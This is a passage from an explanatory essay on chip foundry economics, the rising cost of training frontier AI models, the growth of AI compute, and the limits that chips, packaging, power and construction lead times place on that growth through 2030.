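Foundries made the largest difference. Before Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987, a designer without a fab had to ask a larger chipmaker for spare capacity, and that chipmaker put its own products first and might copy the design. TSMC sold no chips of its own, so it could serve companies that competed with one another. Outside engineers could design for a factory without knowing all its secrets because they had standard design software and process design kits, which describe each manufacturing process in detail.

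This arrangement let chip companies pay per wafer instead of paying for a fab. Brian Albrecht, Geoffrey Manne, David Teece and Mario Zúñiga argue in the ICLE white paper that pooling orders also keeps the machines busy, because demand for phones, graphics cards and network equipment rises and falls at different times.

Someone still has to pay for a fab before the orders arrive. When Apple approached TSMC in 2010 about making the iPhone's processor, Chang agreed to take only half the order. Even for that half, TSMC had to borrow $7 billion, invest $9 billion and assign 6,000 employees to get a fab running in eleven months. When capacity is scarce, customers may take on some of the risk. By late 2021, during the chip shortage, TSMC had received about $3.8 billion in advance payments for future capacity.

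Chipmakers also shared the cost of developing machines. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought a combined 23% of ASML for about €3.9 billion and promised another €1.4 billion for its research on extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) and 450 mm wafers. The investment gave all three access to EUV, but each still had to judge when it was ready. Intel, which had contributed the most, tried to make its 10 nm chips with older machines and lost its lead because of the resulting delays, while TSMC and Samsung went ahead with EUV.

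Research consortia worked at an earlier stage. Fourteen American companies formed Sematech in 1987, and in its first years the federal government paid about half of its annual budget of roughly $200 million. At imec, a research centre in Belgium, chipmakers and toolmakers test new processes together before they are ready for production. A consortium can save its members from repeating the same experiments, but each member still has to build its own fab, which takes most of the money.

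Governments have also paid for fabs. Taiwan's government supplied nearly half of TSMC's original capital, and the American CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for factories, in addition to a tax credit. Subsidy lowers the number of wafers a firm must sell to break even, but the firm still needs to know how to make them. ICLE describes about a dozen Chinese fab projects that used up an estimated $50–100 billion from provincial governments and investors without earning revenue. Terafab will test whether a rich newcomer can buy the missing knowledge. It is licensing Intel's process and has held talks with TSMC about help with building and maintaining the plant. Musk has denied that TSMC will take it over (Shilov 2026, *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*).

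### A cycle that can run backwards

Thompson and Spanuth see the consolidation as part of a larger reversal. For decades, better processors brought in the sales that paid for the next ones. But when chips improve more slowly, customers replace them less often, sales grow more slowly, and the next node becomes harder to finance. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were replacing their PCs every five or six years instead of every four. The average time Americans kept their phones rose from 23 months in 2014 to 31 months in 2018.

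Slower progress also encourages buyers to leave general-purpose processors for specialised ones. Designing a specialised chip is expensive, and when ordinary processors improved by 48% a year, they soon caught up with it. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that a chip twice as fast as an ordinary processor was then worth designing only if buyers needed about a million copies. When ordinary processors improve by 8% a year, that number drops to about 81,000. As more buyers switch, general-purpose processors lose some of the sales that funded their improvement.

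They extended the trends and found that the market would support only one leading-edge manufacturer by some point between 2026 and 2032. They did not expect this to happen, but argued that the trends could not continue and that manufacturers would have to introduce new nodes much less often. New nodes have since become somewhat less frequent. TSMC began volume production at 7 nm in 2018, 5 nm in 2020, 3 nm at the end of 2022 and 2 nm at the end of 2025, so the gap between nodes grew from about two years to three. With 2026 nearly over, three leading-edge manufacturers remain.

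AI is a large part of the reason. AI chips are the biggest example of the specialisation that Thompson and Spanuth predicted, but they sell in such numbers, and at such high prices, that they have become one of the main sources of funds for new nodes rather than taking money away from the leading edge. Worldwide chip sales grew by nearly 8% a year from 2016 to 2024, up from 5% over the previous two decades. AI data centres also need ordinary processors, which is why Intel is short of server chips while its PC business is shrinking. Capacity is now so tight that some of TSMC's customers are looking for a second supplier, as Rojas notes, which gives Intel a better chance of finding the customers it needs.

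Growth of 8% is still below the 13% at which fixed costs were rising, so the old pressure has eased but not disappeared. The leading edge also depends more than before on a single use, AI. If AI companies cut their orders, foundries would be left with fabs built for a much larger market, and that pressure could increase again.

### What the survivors gained and what others lost

TSMC gained the most. It makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, and in 2024 it kept about 56% of its revenue after production costs. Much of that goes back into new fabs, which is ICLE's main defence of such profits. ICLE sees them as the reward for a risky investment, lasting only until a rival takes the lead at the next node. TSMC overtook Intel, which shows that a leader can lose its place. But TSMC was already one of the few firms still competing at the leading edge, and none of the firms that dropped out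 has yet returned, though ICLE mentions reports that UMC may try.

Buyers lost alternative suppliers more than they lost quality. In Ford and Stern's example, a tenfold larger market with slightly fewer firms has products about three times as good at prices only about a tenth higher. Customers are better off in that model, but it leaves out earthquakes, wars and failed nodes. When there were 25 manufacturers, a buyer let down by one could turn to others. Apple tried dividing its processors between Samsung and TSMC, but its chip team found managing both suppliers so difficult that the company settled on TSMC alone. IBM had a ten-year agreement with GlobalFoundries and still had to find a new manufacturer when GlobalFoundries changed its plans.

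Governments lost influence over chip design as well as alternative suppliers. *Reinventing High Performance Computing* (Reed, Gannon and Dongarra, 2022) describes how government orders for supercomputers once shaped the computers that everyone else later bought. The newest American machines cost about $600 million each, a small sum compared with the budgets of cloud and smartphone companies, which now have far more influence over what chip designers make. The chip shortage of the early 2020s also showed how many industries and countries depended on a handful of foundries. The United States is now funding some of that capacity at home through grants to TSMC, Samsung and Intel and a stake in Intel.

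## What a frontier model costs to train

### From operations to dollars

Developers seldom publish the cost of a training run, but outsiders can estimate it if they know roughly how many operations the run took. Most AI chips are GPUs (graphics processing units, which Nvidia first sold for video games), and analysts measure their work in GPU-hours, meaning one chip running for one hour:

GPU-hours = training FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

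cost = GPU-hours × cost per GPU-hour

Peak FLOP per second is the chip's top speed. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP might use chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation, each chip does 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run would need about 69 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $139 million. The table changes one input at a time.

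| Change | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 million | $139 million |
| Utilisation falls to 30% | 93 million | $185 million |
| Peak speed doubles | 35 million | $69 million |
| A GPU-hour costs $4 | 69 million | $278 million |
| The run takes 10^27 FLOP | 694 million | $1.39 billion |

An H100's peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit ones. A developer that can train in 8 bits without harming the model therefore roughly halves its training bill on the same chips.

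For Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the formula gives $53 million, close to Epoch AI's estimate of $50 million. It is less accurate for newer chips. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a post by the coding-model start-up Magic, reports that a run with about half the compute of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 model) costs around $0.5 million on Nvidia's GB200, and a run ten times larger costs about $4 million. The formula gives $0.2 million and $2.2 million. At Magic's prices, 10^26 FLOP would cost $260–320 million, so the formula's $139 million could easily be too low by a factor of two.

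Finishing the 69 million GPU-hours in under four months requires about 25,000 chips. If each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the servers and network, the cluster costs $1 billion.

### Growth of 2.4 times a year

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard estimate of how these costs have grown. It estimates costs in three ways for 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release.

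Their main method counts energy and the hardware used up in training, so the result depends on how fast chips lose value. They assumed that the computing a dollar buys grows by about 38% a year, so a chip is worth about 72% of its price a year after purchase. At that rate, the $40,000 chip in the example costs about $1.47 an hour when new, before electricity. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train on hardware that cost $800 million to buy.

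If new chips improved by less each year, old ones would hold their value for longer, and the amortised cost of a training run would fall under this accounting, even though the developer had paid just as much for its hardware.

The second method multiplies GPU-hours by what cloud companies charge to rent chips. Its estimates are about twice as high as the first method's on average, probably because large developers own their chips or negotiate discounts. The third method adds the cost of staff and experiments. Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models because it needs much more information.

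Training costs have grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, according to the main method, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Rental prices give almost the same rate, 2.5. Excluding models trained on TPUs, which Google designs for its own use, raises the rate to about 3. Google's costs are the hardest to estimate because it does not sell TPUs, so they have no purchase price.

AI chips account for about 44% of the cost of a final training run, the rest of the servers for 29%, the network between them for 17% and energy for 9%. Over a model's whole development, research staff account for 29–49% of the cost, including their pay in company equity, while hardware accounts for 47–64% and energy for only 2–6%.

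If training costs rise by a factor of 2.4 each year from GPT-4's $40 million, the most expensive publicly announced model will cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year.

Epoch AI has since added newer models and still finds growth of 2.4 times a year. The last column of the table shows what GPT-4's cost would have grown to at that rate.

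| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimated cost | Trend from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | $40 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | $30 million | $75 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $50 million | $130 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $500 million | $300 million |

These data are a weak test of the forecast because the set includes only one model released after August 2024, Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI. The newest OpenAI model in the set is GPT-4, and there are no Claude models. Grok 4 is above the line, so a billion-dollar run by 2027 is believable, but one model is too little evidence that the rest of the frontier is on the same path.

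Training costs have grown much faster than fab costs under Rock's law. Over ten years, a cost that doubles every four years rises about 6-fold, while a cost that multiplies by 2.4 every year rises about 6,000-fold. (The confidence interval on the 2.4 gives a range of 1,000-fold to 42,000-fold.) Training costs could grow that fast because they started so low. Google's translation model GNMT cost about $200,000 to train in 2016, less than many single machines in a fab. After ten years of growth at this rate, $200,000 becomes $1.3 billion. Ten more years would turn $1 billion into $6 trillion for a single run, roughly 5% of today's world output. Chipmakers have sustained Rock's law for more than half a century, but no one could sustain 2.4-fold annual growth for that long.

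### Bigger clusters, longer runs and cheaper computing

Training compute has grown even faster than cost. Epoch AI found that the compute behind the largest models has risen about 4.2 times a year since 2018. Each year developers used 1.69 times as many chips, each chip was 1.41 times as fast, and runs lasted 1.53 times as long. (These multiply to 3.6 and not 4.2 because some models lack data on one factor or another.)

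A faster chip usually costs more, so chip speed doesn't show how much of the growth in compute developers had to pay for. As a rough estimate, if compute grows by a factor of 4.2 a year and cost by a factor of 2.4, each dollar buys 1.75 times as many operations as the year before. Longer training runs account for a factor of 1.53 in the yearly rise in cost, which leaves a factor of 1.57 for more expensive clusters.

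| Source of growth in compute | Factor per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More expensive clusters | 1.57 | 31% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | 30% |
| More operations per dollar | 1.75 | 39% |

The split between clusters and run length is uncertain. Cottier and colleagues used a slower growth rate for run length, 1.2 times a year, which makes more expensive clusters account for about half of all the growth. Cheaper computing accounts for about two fifths either way, which is more than better chips alone would explain. The 38% yearly improvement that Cottier and colleagues assumed for chips is for arithmetic at a fixed precision. The rest probably comes from less precise arithmetic and better utilisation, though some of it may come from comparing two different sets of models.

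Developers can't keep increasing compute by making training runs longer. If runs started at three months and lengthened by a factor of 1.53 each year, they would take more than two years by the end of year five, and competitors who started later with better chips and methods would finish first. Once run lengths stop growing, a developer that wants to keep increasing compute by a factor of 4.2 a year has to increase its spending on clusters by a factor of 2.4 a year instead of 1.57. The gains from switching to less precise arithmetic must also end at some point, because there are only so many bits to drop.

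### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

In December 2026 Anthropic reported that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. This is evidence against the assumption, made in forecasts of billion-dollar models, that the best models are also among those that use the most compute.

Two of the company's co-founders, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, shared the news, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish said that outsiders often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. Kaplan attributed this to better algorithms, which he said had become the main source of growth in capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites a later post in which McCandlish clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning.

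If training compute had grown 4.2 times a year since GPT-4, a model released in mid-2026 would have taken about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twenty times Anthropic's figure. Training costs would have reached about $700 million by then if they had followed their trend, whereas the formula gives $139 million for 10^26 FLOP, or perhaps twice that at 2026 prices. Grok 4 was trained a year earlier with at least five times as much compute as most of these models.

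This does not refute the trend of 2.4 times a year, which is based on the most compute-intensive models and includes no data on Claude. The largest runs may still be heading for $1 billion. But a developer evidently did not need a run that large to reach the frontier in 2026, so the trend is a poor guide to the cost of staying there.

How did outsiders get it wrong? Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes from public clues, explained his own error in a reply to backslashN. He had started from the price that Anthropic charges for its Opus 4 series of models and worked back to how large a model could be sold profitably at that price. That gave 650 billion active parameters (the ones the model uses for any given token). He assumed 120 training tokens for each. With six FLOP per parameter per token, the total is

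6 × (650 × 10^9) × (120 × 650 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^26

Nesov's revised guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per parameter, which gives 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The number of parameters enters the formula twice, once directly and once through the number of tokens, so fairly modest errors in the inputs produced a fourfold error in the result. Many outside estimates rest on similar chains of inference.

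The first of several gaps in Anthropic's statement is the word "most", which allows for exceptions. Nesov thinks that Mythos and Fable, the company's largest models, took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He guesses 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5, or about $420 million by the formula. If so, Anthropic's most expensive released model cost ten times as much to train as GPT-4 did about three years earlier. Costs would then have grown roughly 2.1 times a year, which is within the estimated range but at its low end. These figures are guesses, and Nesov has just had to cut an earlier guess by three quarters, though he is open about that.

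The statement also covers only released models. Anthropic had three unreleased ones by November, and the best was well ahead of anything it sold. The next model, whose pretraining the company has postponed to January 2027, may be much larger. Nesov expects it to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would cost $2.1 billion by the formula and put Anthropic above the old trend. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP for a run. Both could be right, since a company with the money may choose a bigger run than it needs.

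And the statement is about one company. OpenAI and Google may train their best models with much more compute, or with less.

A count of one model's operations can also miss computation that other models contributed. A large model may generate training data for a smaller one, or the smaller one may learn to copy the larger one's predictions. Anyone counting the smaller model's FLOP then has to decide how much of the larger model's compute to include.

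### Where the rest of the computing goes

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). That was 58% of its revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the filing behind these figures showed revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss. About seven months of computing and infrastructure spending at the third-quarter rate would pay for a $22.6 billion fab.

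Anthropic's spending in one quarter would cover about seventy training runs of 10^26 FLOP at $139 million each. Training four models of that size during the quarter, even at $350 million each, would have used 14% of the money. Unless Anthropic's unreleased models used vastly more compute than its released ones, most of the spending went elsewhere.

Serving customers accounts for a large part of the compute spent on a frontier model. Running a finished model takes about a third as many FLOP per token as pretraining it, so serving matches pretraining once users have put three times as many tokens through the model as it was trained on. For a model trained on 27 trillion tokens, as in Nesov's revised guess, that is 81 trillion tokens, which takes less than three months at a trillion tokens a day.

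Serving a model also tends to use less of each chip's computing capacity than training does. The model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch its parameters from memory for every token, so they often sit idle waiting. Companies reduce this idle time by answering many users at once.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because the model has to write out its attempts before they can be graded. By the formula, spending 10^25 FLOP on attempts would cost $56 million at 10% utilisation, compared with $14 million at 40%. The reinforcement learning would then cost 40% as much as a 10^26 FLOP pretraining run, with a tenth of the operations. A model that took 10^26 FLOP in total could therefore cost well over $139 million. If half of its operations ran at 10% utilisation, it would cost about $350 million.

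Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model, including failed attempts and tests, takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. For GPT-4, they put the hardware cost of the whole project at $90 million, more than double the $40 million for the final run. Their evidence came from models from 2020 to 2022, when reinforcement learning was a small final step in training. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic now runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each a set of tasks with a way of scoring them. Researchers have to build and test every environment.

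Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how it divides its computing, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. During one week in July 2026, AI-driven research and development used about 12% of the company's research computing, and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The first figure points to a cost that hardly existed when GPT-4 came out. AI agents can plan and run experiments around the clock, so the number of researchers no longer limits how much computing a lab can use. Both figures are shares of research computing only, so they don't show how the $9.9 billion divides between research and customers.

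Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on serving users. Final training runs of released models accounted for only a minority of the $5 billion. OpenAI has many more users now, so the share spent on serving them has probably changed a lot.

Total spending on computing has grown faster than the cost of a training run. Anthropic's rose from $433 million in 2023 to a latest rate of nearly $40 billion a year, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* by Epoch AI's Josh You, who estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Some of Anthropic's increase comes from higher prices rather than more chips. Its third-quarter bill included $5 billion in commitments for short-term computing, which 钛媒体 says cost much more than the same computing under contracts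 lasting several years.

Serving costs rise when customers use the models more, and those customers pay, but a developer has to fund research from profits or investors' money. A developer that ran short would probably cut experiments first and keep the final training run, which is cheap by comparison and produces a model to sell. It would still release models, but each would improve less on the last because the developer had tried fewer ideas.

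The largest developers have been able to increase their compute this quickly partly because they started with a small share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta probably used less than half. They can therefore increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows for a while, by taking over compute that others now use, but within a few years their growth may depend much more on how many new chips the world can make.

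## What chips, power and building times allow

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If they started with 25% and their compute grew fourfold a year, the same rate as Anthropic's spending, while the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it within three years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

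Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated how large a training run each physical limit would allow by 2030. It counted chips in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power, and measured power in gigawatts. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
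| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Communication delays | Networks similar to today's | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 400 times the compute of Grok 4, would probably be feasible by 2030. Training compute would reach that level by then if it grew fourfold a year. Epoch AI expected developers to run short of power first and chips second.

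### Wafers, packaging and memory

In 2024 AI needed a small share of the world's advanced wafers. The two million H100s expected that year would take up about 5% of TSMC's 5 nm capacity, so Epoch AI expected packaging and memory to limit chip production more than wafer supply would.

Wafers are now scarce too. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported shortages at both of TSMC's newest nodes in September. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large. He couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their requests, according to 郑 (2026) in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

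TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, but it is making an exception for 3 nm. It is adding new fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan and converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm work. It also expects to more than double its 2 nm capacity in 2027. TSMC described these plans on its October earnings call, transcribed in 张's *台积电法说会*. Its finance chief added that equipment was in short supply, so TSMC has to order early even with $126 billion in cash and securities.

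After a wafer is made, its processors still have to be packaged with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data much faster than ordinary memory can. The memory has to sit very close to the processor. TSMC joins the two with a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). In December 2023 it could package about 14,500 wafers a month this way, and it was on track to reach about 34,000 by the end of 2024. It planned to expand this capacity by 60% a year through 2026, which would have taken it to about 87,000 wafers a month.

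TSMC has done much better than that, roughly doubling its CoWoS capacity each year. The bank Mizuho now puts capacity for 2026 at 140,000 wafers a month, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026). Wei still called capacity "extremely tight" in July, according to Wang (2026) in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, cites market talk that it will reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027. The machines for that expansion take at least seven to nine months to arrive.

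Memory is harder to track. In 2024 makers had sold nearly all their HBM output until 2026, and one forecast put production growth at 45% a year to 2028. At that rate, output in 2026 would be about three times the 2023 level, while packaging capacity has risen almost tenfold. Packaging lines could hardly be so busy if memory had grown that slowly, so memory makers have probably expanded much faster than the forecast. They can switch production lines from ordinary memory to HBM, which leaves less memory for phones and PCs. At TSMC's October call, an analyst still listed HBM as a possible constraint.

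### Electricity and the grid

An H100 needs about 1,700 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. The 16,000 that trained Llama 3.1-405B therefore needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP takes about 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected savings by 2030. Chips would be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double the efficiency again, and runs would last three times as long:

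27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

The United States has about 1,200 GW of generating capacity, so it could spare 6 GW, but getting that much to one developer is harder. By 2026 the largest AI data centre, Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, had about 1.1 GW of power and capital costs of $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in July 2026 that AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state.

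Power stations are affordable. Paying for gas plants to run all their H100s would add about 20% to developers' hardware costs, rising to about 40% by 2030 because newer chips use more power per dollar of hardware. Time is the bigger problem. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build, and a large transformer takes up to two years to arrive. But in 2024, new American power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transmission lines took about ten years. Developers can avoid some of the wait by building next to a power station or generating their own electricity.

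So far, data centre builders seem to be managing to get their sites built and powered. TSMC sent its own teams to check construction and power supply at American data centres and reported good results in October 2026. TSMC wants to reassure investors, but it would also lose a great deal if it built fabs for chips that data centres didn't have the power to run.

The weaker part of the 2024 estimate for training across many sites is the share of power it gives to a single run. It assumed that AI data centres in the United States would have about 30 GW by 2030, that one company would control a third of that, and that it would put 80% of its share, or 8 GW, into one run. Epoch AI has since estimated that training takes only about a third of AI's power, with experiments and serving customers taking the rest. With that split, the run would get about 3.3 GW, roughly half of what it needs. A developer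 could still shift more power to training, leaving less for its customers and research.

### Delays inside one very large run

Adding chips speeds up a training run only up to a point. The chips process a batch of text, exchange their corrections to the model, update it and only then start on the next batch. Each update takes a minimum time because signals must travel between chips and the model's layers must run in sequence. Larger batches reduce the number of updates needed, but beyond a certain size the extra text in each batch does little to improve the model.

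Suppose a developer trains one model in data centres across the United States, linked by an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each update needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds. That allows about 240 million updates in 300 days. At 60 million tokens per update, the model could be trained on 1.4 × 10^16 tokens, enough for a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. The amount of data the network can carry sets a tighter limit. With one of the fast network switches available in 2024, each update to a model of 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds, which limits the run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. More and faster switches should raise that limit at least tenfold by 2030, at modest cost compared with the chips.

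Moving data between chips within a site also takes time. Longterm Wiki summarises another Epoch AI paper, which found that in training runs beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, the chips then available would spend longer moving data than calculating. The paper put the absolute limit near 2 × 10^31 FLOP. A site with a million H100 equivalents, about the size of the largest due by late 2026, could do 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. These delays could therefore begin to matter at sites about six times as large, unless networks improve first.

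### The 2024 forecast so far

Chip supply is ahead of what the forecast needed. Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would require about 100 million H100 equivalents worldwide, if one developer could get a fifth of them. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the total above 15 million in January. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in early 2028. Growth of 1.6-fold a year would reach that level by 2030.

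The largest sites have also kept pace. If training compute grows fourfold a year from Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP, almost exactly what a million H100 equivalents can do in 100 days. Grok 4 is still the largest known run, with about a seventh of that compute, though a larger secret run is possible. The forecast was about what would be feasible, and on that it has held up well.

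### Why bigger clusters take longer to build

The 2024 study took little account of the time investors need to decide. In a later essay, Epoch AI argued that this delay will slow the growth of compute even if no physical limit does. Investors could in principle pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, but they would lose an enormous sum if they overestimated the returns. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to expand perhaps tenfold at a time, waiting after each step to see whether the new models earn money.

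The wait includes the lead time, which Epoch AI defines as the time from planning a new model to deploying it. Lead time grows with the size of the investment because a larger project needs things that do not exist yet.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
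| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a fab substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A cloud company may have a few hundred chips free within days, but Meta once waited six months for 10,000 chips. Upgrading a fab takes about two years because ASML needs 12–18 months to deliver its machines, and the chipmaker must then install them and raise the yield. A new fab takes around three years to build, plus time for permits. From the top to the bottom of the table, investment rises about 10,000-fold and the wait grows by four to five years, so each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year.

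If a developer has $10 billion of computing equipment and that stock grows 2.2 times a year, it reaches $100 billion in 2.9 years and $1 trillion in 5.8. Under the rule, the step to $100 billion takes one extra year, or 3.9 years, and the step to $1 trillion takes two extra years, or 4.9, for a total of 8.8 years. Yearly growth falls from 2.2 times to 1.8 and then to 1.6, even though the developer never runs out of money and no project fails.

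Epoch AI applied the rule to OpenAI, which it thought had more than $15 billion of compute in 2025, also growing 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI would reach $1 trillion around 2030 on the old trend, but lead times delay this to around 2035. The simple method above gives about 2033 from the same starting point, so the date depends on how the delays are added up.

Epoch AI gave several reasons why the effect might be smaller. Investors may learn to predict returns without waiting for deployment, for example from benchmarks that track economic value more closely. Builders can apply for permits before they have the money, and xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days when one to two years was normal. A government could pay for a crash programme, and robots might eventually speed up construction. Epoch AI also thought that a tenfold increase might add only four months instead of eight, though the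 figure of eight is inconsistent with its own rule, which gives a year. At four months per tenfold increase, the delay in the example shrinks from three years to one.

The rule applies to a developer's total compute, not directly to its training runs. Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of their chips, which would leave fewer for the experiments that lead to better methods. After that, the growth of training runs would have to slow too.

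### What builders have managed since

The slowdown has not yet appeared in developers' spending. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year, faster than the 2.2-fold annual growth in the forecast, though some of that may reflect higher prices. One reason is that developers can rent far more computing than the table implies. Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 included $5 billion in commitments for short-term computing, well over a hundred times the $30 million at which waiting was supposed to begin. Cloud companies had ordered the chips and started the buildings long before, without always knowing who would use them. The lead time remains, but the cloud companies wait and take the risk, and developers will benefit only as long as those companies keep building ahead of demand.

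Some large sites have also progressed faster than expected. The lead-time essay cited Meta's Hyperion data centre as an example of a slow project, due in late 2029 or 2030. But by June 2026, Epoch AI expected it to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents in January 2028. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

The sites planned for 2027 fall short of the seven-month trend. Epoch AI's list has no new record between July 2026, when Elon Musk's Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents, and October 2027, when a Google site should reach 2.0 million. The trend would reach about 3.9 million by then. Hyperion would narrow the gap three months later, by which time the trend would be at 5.2 million. This fits the lead-time argument, though companies may have unannounced sites or speed up existing ones.

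Fabs take much less time to build when a company can repeat something it has just done. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, where it already makes such chips, with volume production due in the first half of 2028. That is less than two years, compared with the four to five years in the table. Its possible 2 nm plant in Texas, a new location, would not produce chips until 2031.

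### AI and chipmaking depend on each other

AI developers have few alternatives if TSMC invests too little. According to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, TSMC makes more than 90% of the advanced logic chips in AI servers. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all need ASML's machines. TSMC also relies heavily on AI. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips along with PC and server processors, brought in 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 21% from smartphones.

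In July TSMC raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as $64B* (van Gerven, 2026) reported that 70–80% would go to leading-edge nodes and 10–20% to packaging, testing and related work. Morningstar saw the increase as a response to larger 2027 budgets at the big cloud companies. In October TSMC left the plan unchanged but raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Analysts expect TSMC to invest about $75 billion in 2027, and some expect as much as $90 billion.

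TSMC also plans to raise prices on advanced nodes by 5–10% in 2027, with another 10–15% for customers who want more high-performance chips than they first ordered, according to Shilov's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (2026). In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that some customers may have to pay in advance.

Wafer prices barely affect AI companies' costs. About 60 chips the size of an H100 fit on a wafer, so at $20,000 a wafer, each chip's share is around $330 before allowing for defects. A 25% rise adds about $80 to a product that sells for around $30,000. The increase matters more to phone makers, whose products are much cheaper, which is partly why AI has been able to take over so much leading-edge capacity.

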